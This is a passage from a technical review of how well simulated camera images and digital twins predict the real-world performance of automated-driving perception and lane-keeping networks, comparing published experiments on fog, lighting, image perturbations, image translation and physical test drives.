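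Two errors cancel out to produce this close agreement. On the new clones, the system missed 7.1% of the cars, compared with 3.4% on the real videos, but only 0.2% of its detections were false, compared with 3.7%. Missing twice as many cars is a serious difference in a collision test. Cabon and colleagues tuned the tracker's settings for each pair of videos, which also favoured agreement, whereas a real car has to use the same settings everywhere.

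Better graphics did not bring every result closer to reality. For a network that estimates depth from a single camera, the average relative error in one scene was 10.8% on the real video, 15.7% on the old clone and 22.6% on the new one. For a method that estimates depth from two cameras, errors were instead 24 to 40% smaller on the new clones than on the real videos in four of the five scenes. A simulated street can therefore be harder than the real one for one piece of software and easier for another, so testers cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin to simulated scores.

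Virtual KITTI also includes foggy and rainy versions of each scene, which have no real counterparts. Simulated rain lowered the tracking score by 30 percentage points with the old graphics and 17 with the new. Without a recording of the same drive in real rain, nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

### A proving ground with fog and rain

In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* (2020), Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues built one traffic scene on a proving ground and tested it under day, night, fog and rain conditions. They reproduced the scene in two simulation programs, ran video of the real and simulated drives through an object detector already in series production for automated driving, and compared the detector's scores. Using two simulators makes it easier to tell a fault in one program from a weakness of simulation in general, and using a production detector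 avoids the objection that a laboratory model might be unusually fragile.

A closely related experiment shows how difficult such a comparison is. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested software that marks where in the image the car can drive. In an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, they parked the test car behind a dummy cyclist, with a soft dummy car in the oncoming lane. They set the lights to 13 lux for night and 470 lux for day, which is about as bright as a well-lit office and far darker than a street in daylight. They also filled the hall with artificial fog that reduced visibility to 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in the simulator CarMaker, placing a virtual camera at the real camera's measured position.

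The table gives the difference between the simulated and real results, as a percentage of the real result.

| Condition | Share of free pixels marked as free | Share of occupied pixels marked as occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog | 335.0% | 0.6% |

Reway, Drechsler and colleagues consider the simulation good enough for day and night but not for fog, because CarMaker's fog model lacks the physical quantities that define real fog. They attribute the 335% error in fog to simulated frames in which the software found no free space. This is puzzling, because a simulated rate can fall at most 100% below the real one, so an error of 335% would mean that the software found over four times as much free space in the simulated fog as in the real fog. The near-perfect agreement on occupied pixels in fog means little, since software that marks almost everything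 as occupied will score well on that measure in both real and simulated scenes.

The example frames are more worrying than the percentages. By day, the software told the real dummy cyclist apart from the bicycle, but in the simulation it missed the cyclist and reported a nonexistent vehicle on the left kerb. At night it missed the simulated cyclist again. These are single frames, and others may differ, but they show that the software can miss a person even when pixel counts differ by less than 9%.

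Blending would avoid substitutions such as the tall buildings that stood in for the hall's walls. But in fog, the software would have to fade the virtual cyclist to match the real fog. By the usual definition of visibility, a dark object 10 metres away keeps only about 22% of its contrast when visibility is 20 metres. An overlay without this fading would show the cyclist at full contrast and make the test too easy.

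### A hundred pedestrians in a fog chamber

Régnier and colleagues describe a second experiment from their 2023 test campaign, with more people. One hundred pedestrians in varied clothes, some carrying umbrellas, boxes or a snowboard, walked the same route through a French fog and rain facility. A simulator reproduced the facility and the route with 36 virtual people. In a third version, which the researchers call hybrid, a real camera filmed the simulated images on a screen in a dark room. The team ran YOLOv3, a common object detector, on daytime images from all three versions. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

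| Images | Clear air | Fog, 23 m visibility | Fog, 10 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.08 |
| Simulated | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.15 |
| Screen filmed by a real camera | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.22 |

In clear air and moderate fog, the real and simulated scores were within 0.03 of each other. In dense fog, the simulated pedestrians were easier to detect, and at the stricter threshold the simulated score was almost double the real one. A tester who relied on these simulated results would overestimate how well the system detects real pedestrians in dense fog.

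The agreement in moderate fog is also weaker evidence than it seems. The simulator's built-in fog was so poor that the researchers added stationary smoke and adjusted it until it looked acceptable. The result shows that people can tune artificial fog to resemble fog they have seen, but it doesn't show that the simulator would predict the effect of fog nobody has filmed.

In most cases, using a real camera did not bring the scores closer to reality. The camera added its own noise and blur, but it was filming a screen with limited brightness and contrast. At the stricter threshold, the score on the filmed images was higher in moderate fog than in clear air, which is hard to explain as an effect of fog. The researchers had to transfer the correct boxes from the simulated images to the filmed ones, and small alignment errors in that step could affect the stricter score.

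Reway obtained a different result from a larger comparison of proving-ground drives with laboratory copies, using more than two hours of data from day, night and rain. Stimulating the physical sensors with an artificial scene consistently gave a smaller gap than injecting simulated data directly into the electronics. Perception was mostly worse in the simulated drives than in the real ones, so the simulated drives tended towards false alarms. Reway concluded that daytime tests could justifiably move to simulation, but that tests in bad weather need better weather models or real drives.

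### Newer copies and newer detectors

Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin, or virtual copy, of an 18-kilometre route in CARLA for *DrivIng*, with more than 1,200 handmade buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. For every recorded frame, their software can put each road user back at its measured position, so errors in simulated motion do not build up. The recordings cover day, dusk and night. So far, they have tested detectors only on the real images, where the mAP of a camera-based detector fell from 35.9% by day to 22.4% at night. Running the same detector on the twin would show whether a simulated night is as difficult as a real one.

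*NeuroNCAP* (2024) compares real images with matching ones made by neural rendering, which produces camera views from a scene model learned from real recordings. In its tests, the end-to-end system UniAD detected objects practically as well in the rendered images as in the originals. For VAD, another end-to-end system, the gap was about 3 points on a detection score from 0 to 100. This is strong evidence that the visual gap can be small, but the rendered camera followed the real camera's path, where the scene model has the most information.

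Training experiments also suggest progress. Cabon and colleagues trained a detector on Virtual KITTI and tested it on real videos. With the old graphics, its tracking accuracy was 23 percentage points below that of a detector trained on real images, and with the new graphics it was 12 points below. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in a digital twin and used the matched real and simulated images to train a model that makes simulator images photorealistic. A detector trained on the model's output reached 93% of the mAP of the same detector trained on real images from the region. However, a detector trained on flawed images can still work on the road, whereas an error in a test image can directly change the test result.

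The gap has probably shrunk for clear-weather images along a recorded path, but the studies use different scenes, detectors and scores, so their results do not form a trend. None shows comparable progress in fog or rain.

### When the copy itself is wrong

A difference between paired recordings may come from the simulated sensor or from a mistake in the copied scene. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines this problem for roadside lidar. Its digital twins contained no walking pedestrians, and each simulated scan had about 220,000 points, whereas the real test scans were cropped to 50,000. The virtual objects were smaller and had tighter boxes than the real ones, and one twin was offset from the real sensor's position. Correcting these mistakes improved detection at the real site more than any change to the detector did.

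Labels cause a similar problem in camera studies. Gaidon and colleagues point out that people usually draw KITTI's boxes slightly larger than the cars, with margins that vary between annotators, while the simulator computes exact boxes. If a detector has learned to draw larger boxes, its predictions will overlap less with the exact ones, and part of the measured gap will come from the labels rather than from how the images look. Separating such causes requires experiments that change one visual factor at a time.

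Most paired studies also cover very few places. Five drives around Karlsruhe, one hall in Ingolstadt and one fog chamber cannot represent wet cobblestones, low winter sun or a crowded crossing. Building each simulated copy takes work. Once a team has corrected a copy against a site, good agreement there is weaker evidence of how well simulation will match other sites.

Paired recordings are open-loop tests, so even a perfect copy would leave the effect on driving unknown. If a detector finds a cyclist half a second later in the simulated recording than in the real one, it misses 15 more of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip of the cyclist at 30 frames per second, and its recall falls by only 5 percentage points. But a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that half second, a third of its stopping distance in the dusk test. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61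 report more than one kind of result among perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety.

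## Experiments on rendering, lighting and background

A real recording and its simulated copy differ in many ways at once. In their 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera frame with a similar simulated one and point out differences in overall look, vehicle model, road markings and road users. They note that the effect of these differences on driving needs separate investigation.

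Such an investigation shows one system two versions of the same scene that differ in a single factor. Let $m(x)$ be the system's score on scene $x$, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the same scene with factor $k$ changed. The effect of the factor is the average change in the score:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,m(x^{(k)}) - m(x)\right]$$

The combined effect of several factors may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A little noise may be harmless at noon but hide a dark coat at dusk, and an experiment that adds noise only to daytime images would miss this.

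Knowing which factor causes an error also helps testers choose which kind of test to run, because mixed reality can remove errors caused by a rendered background but not those caused by how the inserted pedestrian looks.

### Noise, sharpness and colour

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, altered camera images in 32 ways, each at five strengths. They set the highest strength by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

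The experiments used two networks, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels every pixel as road, car, tree and so on. It was run on one of the Virtual KITTI drives and scored by how well its labels overlapped with the correct ones (intersection over union, or IoU). DAVE-2, a small end-to-end network that sets the steering and throttle, drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 drives per alteration in each simulator. On unaltered images, SegFormer's IoU was 0.66 and DAVE-2 completed every road.

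An alteration that severely degraded one system's performance often had little effect on the other's. Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and very dark pixels over the image, cut SegFormer's IoU to 0.41 on average and to 0.21 at the greatest strength, but DAVE-2 still completed 48 of 50 drives in Udacity and all 50 in Donkey Car. Sharpening did not change SegFormer's average score, but it sent DAVE-2 off the road in 20 of the 50 Udacity drives. Rendered edges are often sharper than photographed ones, so overly sharp edges in a simulator could be irrelevant to one driving system and a serious problem for another.

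Colour affected speed as well as steering. When the researchers raised the saturation in Donkey Car, 27 of the 50 drives failed, all because the car did not finish within 200 seconds. A tester who measured only the car's position in its lane would have missed these failures.

Results also varied between simulators. With artificial snow on the images, DAVE-2 left the road in 35 drives in Udacity and 2 in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference probably comes from vehicle physics, because Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. But they trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 in each simulator, so the networks may also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in the images.

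These figures measure sensitivity, not the perception gap. DAVE-2 was trained on clean rendered images, so noise was new to it. SegFormer's earlier training included photographs, but the researchers then adapted it to clean rendered images. A system trained only on photographs has already seen noise, but clean simulated images may be unfamiliar to it. The experiment can therefore show which visual differences can impair a network's performance, but not whether a simulator that leaves out noise makes a real car's software look better or worse than it is.

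Adding noise to a finished image is also a rough imitation of a camera. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a sensor element collects $N$ of them on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100, which is why dark parts of a photograph look grainy. This noise enters before demosaicing, which spreads it from single elements into soft clumps. Adding random numbers independently to each finished pixel gives a finer grain, and a network may respond to it differently.

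Physically based camera simulation avoids this problem by calculating the light that reaches the sensor and then imitating the sensor. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019) compares two simulated cameras that differed only in pixel width, 3 or 6 micrometres. The researchers adapted a detection network to 8,000 real photographs and then ran it on simulated traffic scenes. In daylight, the network performed equally well on objects about 5 metres further away when the camera had the smaller pixels.

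Halving the pixel width puts twice as many pixels across a car in each direction, but each pixel collects only a quarter of the light, so photon noise is twice as strong relative to the signal. The researchers expected the larger pixels to have advantages in low light but did not simulate this. Five metres is almost a quarter of the stopping distance in the dusk test, so simulating the wrong sensor could change the test result even if the street were modelled perfectly.

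Training experiments also suggest that camera effects matter. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, added coloured fringes, blur, exposure changes, noise and shifts in colour temperature to synthetic training images. Detectors trained on these images performed better on real city streets. This is only indirect evidence for testers, because the researchers altered the training images rather than the test images.

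The effect of surface textures is harder to isolate. Cabon and colleagues improved the materials and the lighting together when they re-rendered Virtual KITTI, so either could have caused the changes in their scores.

### Daylight, darkness and misplaced sun

Virtual KITTI includes versions of each drive in morning, overcast and sunset light, with the same road and cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran SegFormer on these too, after adapting it only to the normal version. Its IoU was 0.67 in morning light, 0.67 in overcast light and 0.69 at sunset, compared with 0.66 in normal light. In simulated fog and rain it fell to 0.37 and 0.39, respectively.

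The experiment shows that SegFormer tolerates the simulator's sunset, but daylight may still matter with a real camera. A real low sun shines into the lens, causes flare and can overexpose part of the sensor. A simulated pinhole camera renders the sunset as little more than a change of colour.

Darkness had a much larger effect on DAVE-2. The researchers tested the network on a more varied set of roads in Udacity, where it completed only 64% of drives in normal light. When they dimmed the lighting and replaced the image of the sky, the completion rate fell to 57% in the dawn scene and 21% in both the moonlit and starlit scenes. Some of this drop may be due to the new sky rather than the dimmer light.

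Darkening a finished image is a poor substitute for dimming the lights in the scene. When the researchers changed only the brightness of the images, DAVE-2 failed in 4 of 50 Udacity drives. The two experiments used different roads and degrees of darkening, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but there is a physical reason to expect different results. A uniform change in brightness keeps light areas lighter than dark ones, whereas new lighting can make a white lane marking darker than the asphalt beside it.

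The effect of lighting depended on the network's training. After another round of training on images with noise, blur and other artificial alterations, DAVE-2 completed 78% of drives under moonlight, the same as in normal light, though its steering became slightly less smooth. The measured effect of a visual factor therefore applies to the version of the network tested and can change with a software update.

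The more pressing problem for mixed reality is mismatched lighting, such as a sunlit virtual pedestrian inserted into a real building's shadow. The excess brightness makes the pedestrian stand out against a dark wall, which makes the test too easy, but it may make a pedestrian in a dark coat harder to see against a pale wall, which would make the test too hard.

Shen and colleagues compared photographs of real objects with their virtual copies, but a visible difference in shading does not show how many metres earlier or later a detector finds the object. To measure that, a tester would keep the figure and the street fixed, move only the virtual sun, and record the distance of first detection each time. Switching the figure's shadow on and off would test the effect of shadows in the same way. The perturbation benchmark cannot replace this experiment because its alterations change the figure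 and the street together.

### The same road in different surroundings

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested whether the scenery around a road affects how end-to-end networks steer. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written description. In the inpainting method, they kept every road pixel from the Udacity simulator and had the model repaint everything else, for example as a desert or a forest.

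Diffusion models are too slow for a live drive. Inpainting took 1.2 seconds per image and more than tripled the length of a test. The researchers therefore trained a faster network on 2,000 pairs of original and repainted images for each kind of scene. That network took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened the test by 2%.

Four lane-keeping networks then drove through nine kinds of scene, which the researchers had grouped by how much the images differed from the networks' training data. The table shows the combined number of collisions and lane departures with the inpainted surroundings. Each cell covers three drives of 2,000 simulation steps.

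| Network | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Chauffeur | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Epoch | 3 | 5 | 33 |
| Vision transformer | 7 | 16 | 10 |

Surroundings can make a car leave its lane, but the networks differed widely. DAVE-2 drove through autumn, desert and winter scenery without a single failure, while Epoch failed 33 times in the least familiar scenes. The vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, had the most trouble with moderately unfamiliar scenery. It also steered more abruptly than usual, whereas the other three mostly steered more smoothly. Baresi and colleagues suggest that its use of the whole image may make it more sensitive to such changes.

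This is close to a pure test of background, but night and dust change the light and weather as well as the scenery, and the published counts do not separate them from the forest. The fast network also redraws the whole image, whereas inpainting copies the road pixel by pixel. An automatic check rejected images where the road's shape had changed, but subtler changes to the asphalt or lane markings could have got through.

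The background in mixed reality is real, but it may not represent the places where the car will drive. A test track surrounded by grass is unfamiliar scenery for a car meant for the city, and a network like Epoch might steer differently there. The scale-car trial by Lambertenghi and colleagues included a second room with a busier background, but the floor colour, lane-marking width and track layout also changed, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the background.

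Object detectors can depend on surroundings in another way. They usually compute each box from an area larger than the object, so a pedestrian on a pavement and the same pedestrian in the middle of a carriageway are different inputs. This effect is hard to isolate because a new background also changes the contrast at the pedestrian's outline. A dark coat is hard to detect against a dark hedge, whether or not the detector has learned to associate hedges with people. A fair experiment would keep the pedestrian's size, lighting and edge contrast constant and change only the background further from the outline. The lane-keeping results cannot show whether detectors depend on background in this way, since a network can follow a lane without detecting anyone.

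### Changing the appearance and keeping the layout

Image translation aims to change the appearance of an entire image without moving any road, car or person. If a driving system behaves differently on a simulated image and its translated version, and the layout is the same in both, the change in appearance must be the cause.

A common tool is CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part of it, the generator $G$, turns simulated images into imitation photographs. Another part, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real photographs, and the generator learns to defeat it. A second generator, $F$, works in the opposite direction. During training, the two generators also have to minimise this error:

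$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a simulated image and $y$ is a photograph. The formula compares each image with the result of translating it into the other style and back. This encourages $G$ to keep the layout, because otherwise $F$ could not restore the original. CycleGAN needs no matched pairs of simulated and real images, which makes it convenient for driving data.

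Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, compared three image translators on five networks for lane keeping and object detection. Translation narrowed the difference in accuracy between simulated test images and images like those the networks were trained on. It also brought the results of tests on recorded images closer to those of closed-loop simulation, which could save time if testers can trust the recorded tests to identify the cases worth running in simulation.

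The lane-keeping results provide little evidence about real cameras because the task measures a gap between two sets of artificial images, one of which stood in for real images.

Developers also need to choose between translators, which they can do by scoring the realism of their output. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) compares 13 image-quality measures with the behaviour of two networks, YOLOv3 for detecting vehicles and DAVE-2 for steering. The general measures did not consistently agree with the networks' behaviour, but measures adapted to the task agreed better. The best translator for one task was not necessarily the best for the other.

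One of these adapted measures compares only the part of the image that matters to the system. For lane keeping, software marks the road in the original and translated images and scores the similarity of the two shapes from 0 to 1. The score falls if the translation bends the road but is unaffected by changes to the color of the sky. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) instead measures differences in style after separating them from content. This works without matched photographs, but it is not designed to detect differences in content, such as a missing pedestrian.

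In an earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), the researchers picked the CycleGAN version whose translations looked best and treated the car's ability to drive on translated images as implicit evidence that the essential features had survived. Good driving suggests that the road is still visible, but a translator that made lane markings clearer than in reality would pass this check even more easily, and the test would give false confidence.

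### Objects that appear or disappear

CycleGAN's training does not guarantee that a translated image keeps the layout of the simulated scene. The discriminator checks whether an image could belong to the collection of photographs. If the photographs show more parked cars than the simulated streets do, adding cars can make the output of the generator $G$ more likely to pass. The cycle error only partly prevents such changes, because $G$ can remove an object and leave faint traces from which the reverse generator $F$ restores it.

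If the translator erases the pedestrian in the dusk test, the driving system receives an image of an empty road and does not brake. The simulator still has a pedestrian at that position, so it registers a collision and fails the system. This is a false alarm, because no software could have detected a person who was not in the image. If the translator instead adds a parked car at the kerb, the system may slow down for it and then stop in time for a pedestrian it would otherwise have hit. The test result would then give false confidence in the system.

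Such errors also distort the measured effect of appearance. If a detector misses ten more pedestrians on translated images than on the originals, and the translator erased five of those pedestrians, the change in appearance caused only the other five misses.

Baresi and colleagues measured how often this kind of damage occurs. They tested plain inpainting, inpainting with a final pass that smooths the joins, and instruction editing, in which a diffusion model alters the whole image according to a command such as "add trees". Their automatic check compared the shape of the road before and after editing, and rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the images with the final pass and fewer than 1% of the plainly inpainted ones.

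They then asked people to judge 108 pairs of images, half of which the check had accepted. The participants reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs. The researchers report that the check wrongly accepted only 3% of these, but it accepted 3 of the 23 translations that people judged to be damaged, or 13%. It also rejected 16 of the 64 translations that people considered sound.

If 3% of the images in a closed-loop test showed a wrongly shaped road, a car receiving 20 images per second would get a bad one every 1.7 seconds on average. A single bad image might only make the steering twitch, but several in a row could take the car out of its lane.

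The failure counts call for caution for the same reason. Across all three methods, the four networks failed 600 times in 108 drives. Instruction editing accounted for 411 of the failures, inpainting for 97 and inpainting with the final pass for 92. Instruction editing also damaged the road most often and produced the images people found least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks, and found that the instruction-edited images were furthest from the training data. Some of the 411 failures may reveal real weaknesses in the networks, but one cannot tell from the count alone which were caused by faults in the images.

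The researchers also tried the method in CARLA with InterFuser, an end-to-end system that uses three cameras and a lidar. InterFuser committed no infractions on the original images, but it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles on the translated ones. The check now covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, but it compared only their shapes, so it would accept a traffic light whose lamp had turned from red to green. It is therefore uncertain how many of the 25 red-light infractions were InterFuser's mistakes.

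Inserting a virtual pedestrian into a live camera image avoids this problem because the software changes only a known set of pixels. The problem returns if developers pass the blended image through a translator to make the pedestrian look more natural, because the translator may alter the real street too.

The table lists the measured effects by factor. IoU values are averages over five strengths of alteration; the IoU on unaltered images is 0.66. Failed drives are out of 50, with Udacity listed first and Donkey Car second. Empty cells mark factors that none of these experiments isolated.

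| Factor | Measured effect | System tested |
|---|---|---|
| Surface textures alone | | |
| Gaussian noise | IoU 0.43; 7 and 1 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Out-of-focus blur | IoU 0.57; 2 and 0 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Motion blur | IoU 0.63; 8 and 3 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Sharpening | IoU 0.66; 20 and 3 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Contrast | IoU 0.66; 5 and 24 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
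| White balance | IoU 0.66; 3 and 4 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Higher saturation | IoU 0.65; 16 and 27 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Brightness of the finished image | IoU 0.66; 4 and 2 failed drives | SegFormer; DAVE-2 |
| Pixels half as wide | Detection about 5 metres further away in daylight | Detection network |
| Morning, overcast or sunset light | IoU 0.67 to 0.69 | SegFormer |
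| Moonlight or starlight, with a new sky | Completed drives down from 64% to 21% | DAVE-2 in Udacity |
| Direction of the sun alone | | |
| Missing or wrong shadows | | |
| Inserted object lit differently from the street | | |
| Repainted surroundings, same road shape | 97 failures in 36 drives | Four lane-keeping networks |
| Same road user in different surroundings | | |
| Whole appearance, by translation | Smaller difference in accuracy between simulated and training-type images | Five networks for lane keeping and object detection |

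## The same drive in simulation and on a physical vehicle

A network that drives badly on blurred images in a simulator may or may not do the same on a real road. To find out, testers have to run the same drive twice, once entirely in simulation and once with a physical vehicle, as several research groups have done.

### A scale car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) published what they describe as the first comparison between simulation and a physical vehicle for a self-driving electric car. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model with a camera, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. For the digital twin, they built a virtual copy of the track from a photograph and gave the virtual camera the same viewing angle, height and frame rate as the real one.

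The study tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each network had one version trained on 30 laps in the simulator and another trained on 30 laps with the real car. All six versions then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The researchers compared steering angles, the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the network's uncertainty between the simulated and real laps. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the outputs varied. The table shows the size of each difference, based on Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

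| Measure | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Distance from lane centre | Small | Large | Negligible |
| Uncertainty | Negligible | Small | Large |

The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths and the uncertainty differed for all three networks. The real car followed a less smooth path, with sharper turns and more frequent corrections, and its networks had higher uncertainty.

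The real car had no sensor for its position in the lane, so the researchers trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. The estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, or 4% of the track's width. Some of the jaggedness of the real path may therefore be estimation error, and the difference for Epoch is too small to mean much.

### Why similar steering can produce different paths

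Suppose a car travels along a straight road at speed $v$, and its network steers slightly too far to the left by an angle $\delta$, in radians. If the distance between the axles is $L$, the car's sideways displacement after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y \approx \frac{\delta}{2L}(vt)^2$$

A constant steering-angle error of 0.1 degrees moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase, travelling at 15 metres per second, 7 centimetres off course after one second, 29 centimetres after two and 1.2 metres after four. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has crossed the lane line by the fourth second.

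A working network detects the drift and steers back. If it steers 0.5 degrees to the right for every metre the car is left of centre, it cancels the error once the car is 20 centimetres off. A network that steers only 0.1 degrees per metre doesn't cancel the error until the car is a metre off. Both cars then drive straight ahead with a steering angle of zero, even though the second is over the line.

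Comparing the steering angles from a whole lap can hide such a difference, because the comparison ignores the order of the angles and every car that completes the lap turns through the same 360 degrees in total.

Two further studies confirm that errors on recorded images predict driving performance poorly. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 versions of a driving model in CARLA. Two error measures that had done well in earlier research correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. On a small physical car, this weighting helped in short staged scenarios, but on longer outdoor routes the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

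*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports an even clearer mismatch. Of three networks, the one trained only on recorded drives had the lowest error on a separate set of recordings (0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394), but it was the one that failed when driving in a simulator. The other two had learned by driving in simulators and later steered real cars for a group of 500 users.

### Corrupted and adversarial images

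Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images during the drives with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial weather and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. In total, they ran 642 laps, half in the simulator and half on the track. The table shows the combined results for the three networks.

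| Type of image and test | Completed the lap | Left the track but recovered | Left the track for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, simulated | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corrupted, physical | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial, simulated | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial, physical | 14 | 0 | 22 |

Corruptions caused similar numbers of failures on the real car (206) and in the simulator (197), but the simulated car got back onto the track after 45 of its failures and the real car after only 15. The researchers rated severity from 0 to 15, counting early and permanent departures from the track as worse. Average severity rose from 6.0 in simulation to 8.2 on the real car for DAVE-2 (37%), from 6.9 to 8.9 for Chauffeur (29%) and from 9.2 to 9.4 for Epoch (2%).

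The type of corruption mattered too. With altered brightness, contrast or saturation, DAVE-2 completed 7 of 15 simulated laps but only 1 of 15 real ones, while Epoch completed 5 of 15 in both settings. Across all corruptions, Epoch completed 23 laps on the real car and 18 in the simulator, so the real track was not harder for every network.

Adversarial images caused fewer failures on the real car. Chauffeur completed all 12 of its real laps but only 4 of its simulated ones, while DAVE-2 failed every lap in both. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise and variety of real images weaken the attack. But the simulated and real cars used different networks, and the method calculates the pattern from each network's own training images, so the patterns differed too. Software added the pattern directly to the camera images, so the result does not apply to patterns painted on a road or a sign.

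The outcome was equally severe in both environments in 58% of the corruption tests and 56% of the adversarial ones. In the corruption tests, the outcome was worse on the real car 27% of the time and worse in the simulator 15% of the time. None of the adversarial tests had a worse outcome on the real car.

The researchers also analysed 86 tests that the networks had passed in simulation, of which 25 (29%) failed on the real car. False alarms were less common. The published totals imply that the real car completed roughly 30 of the 229 tests that had failed in simulation.

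High uncertainty in the simulator gave some warning of the missed failures. If the testers had repeated only the half of the 86 tests with the highest uncertainty, they would have skipped 44 physical runs and still found 21 of the 25 failures. In the other four, the car left the track and did not return. The paper reports these four as 5%, their share of all 86 tests, but they are 16% of the 25 failures.

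### Combining two simulators

If one simulator is unreliable, a second might expose its mistakes. *Two is Better Than One* tests this idea with BeamNG, which models a vehicle as a deformable structure of masses and springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. The researchers call the pair "digital siblings". They generated 10,260 test roads, ran them in both simulators and grouped them by number of bends and sharpness of curvature. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates:

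$$P_{\text{combined}} = P_{\text{BeamNG}} \times P_{\text{Udacity}}$$

If a network fails on 60% of the roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined score is 30%. If it never fails in one of them, the score is zero. On one group of roads with three bends, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, and the combined score correctly predicted no failure in the reference test.

The combined score correlated better with the reference than either simulator alone in four of six comparisons. For DAVE-2 on ordinary simulated images, the combined score's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. For Chauffeur, BeamNG alone did better, at 0.73 compared with 0.70 for the combined score. On images translated to look like photographs, the combined correlations were only 0.42 to 0.46.

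However, the study used the Donkey Car simulator as its reference, not the physical car, so it does not measure how often simulated failures carry over to reality. The stated justification is an earlier finding that steering angles in the simulator and on the real car are indistinguishable, but the paths in that comparison differed, which weakens the argument.

Multiplying the rates also reduces false alarms at the risk of more missed failures, because a pass in one simulator can cancel a failure in the other. If both simulators leave out the same thing, such as realistic sensor noise, both can give a wrong pass. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) extends the approach to three simulators and assumes that a failure in all three is a true defect, which only a physical test can check.

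### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests on a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Apollo. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

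About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests (two unsafe, three narrowly safe and two comfortably safe) and repeated them in 23 runs at a California test site with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the safe tests (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The exception was a run of a narrowly safe test in which the car came within 1.9 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.9 metres in simulation.

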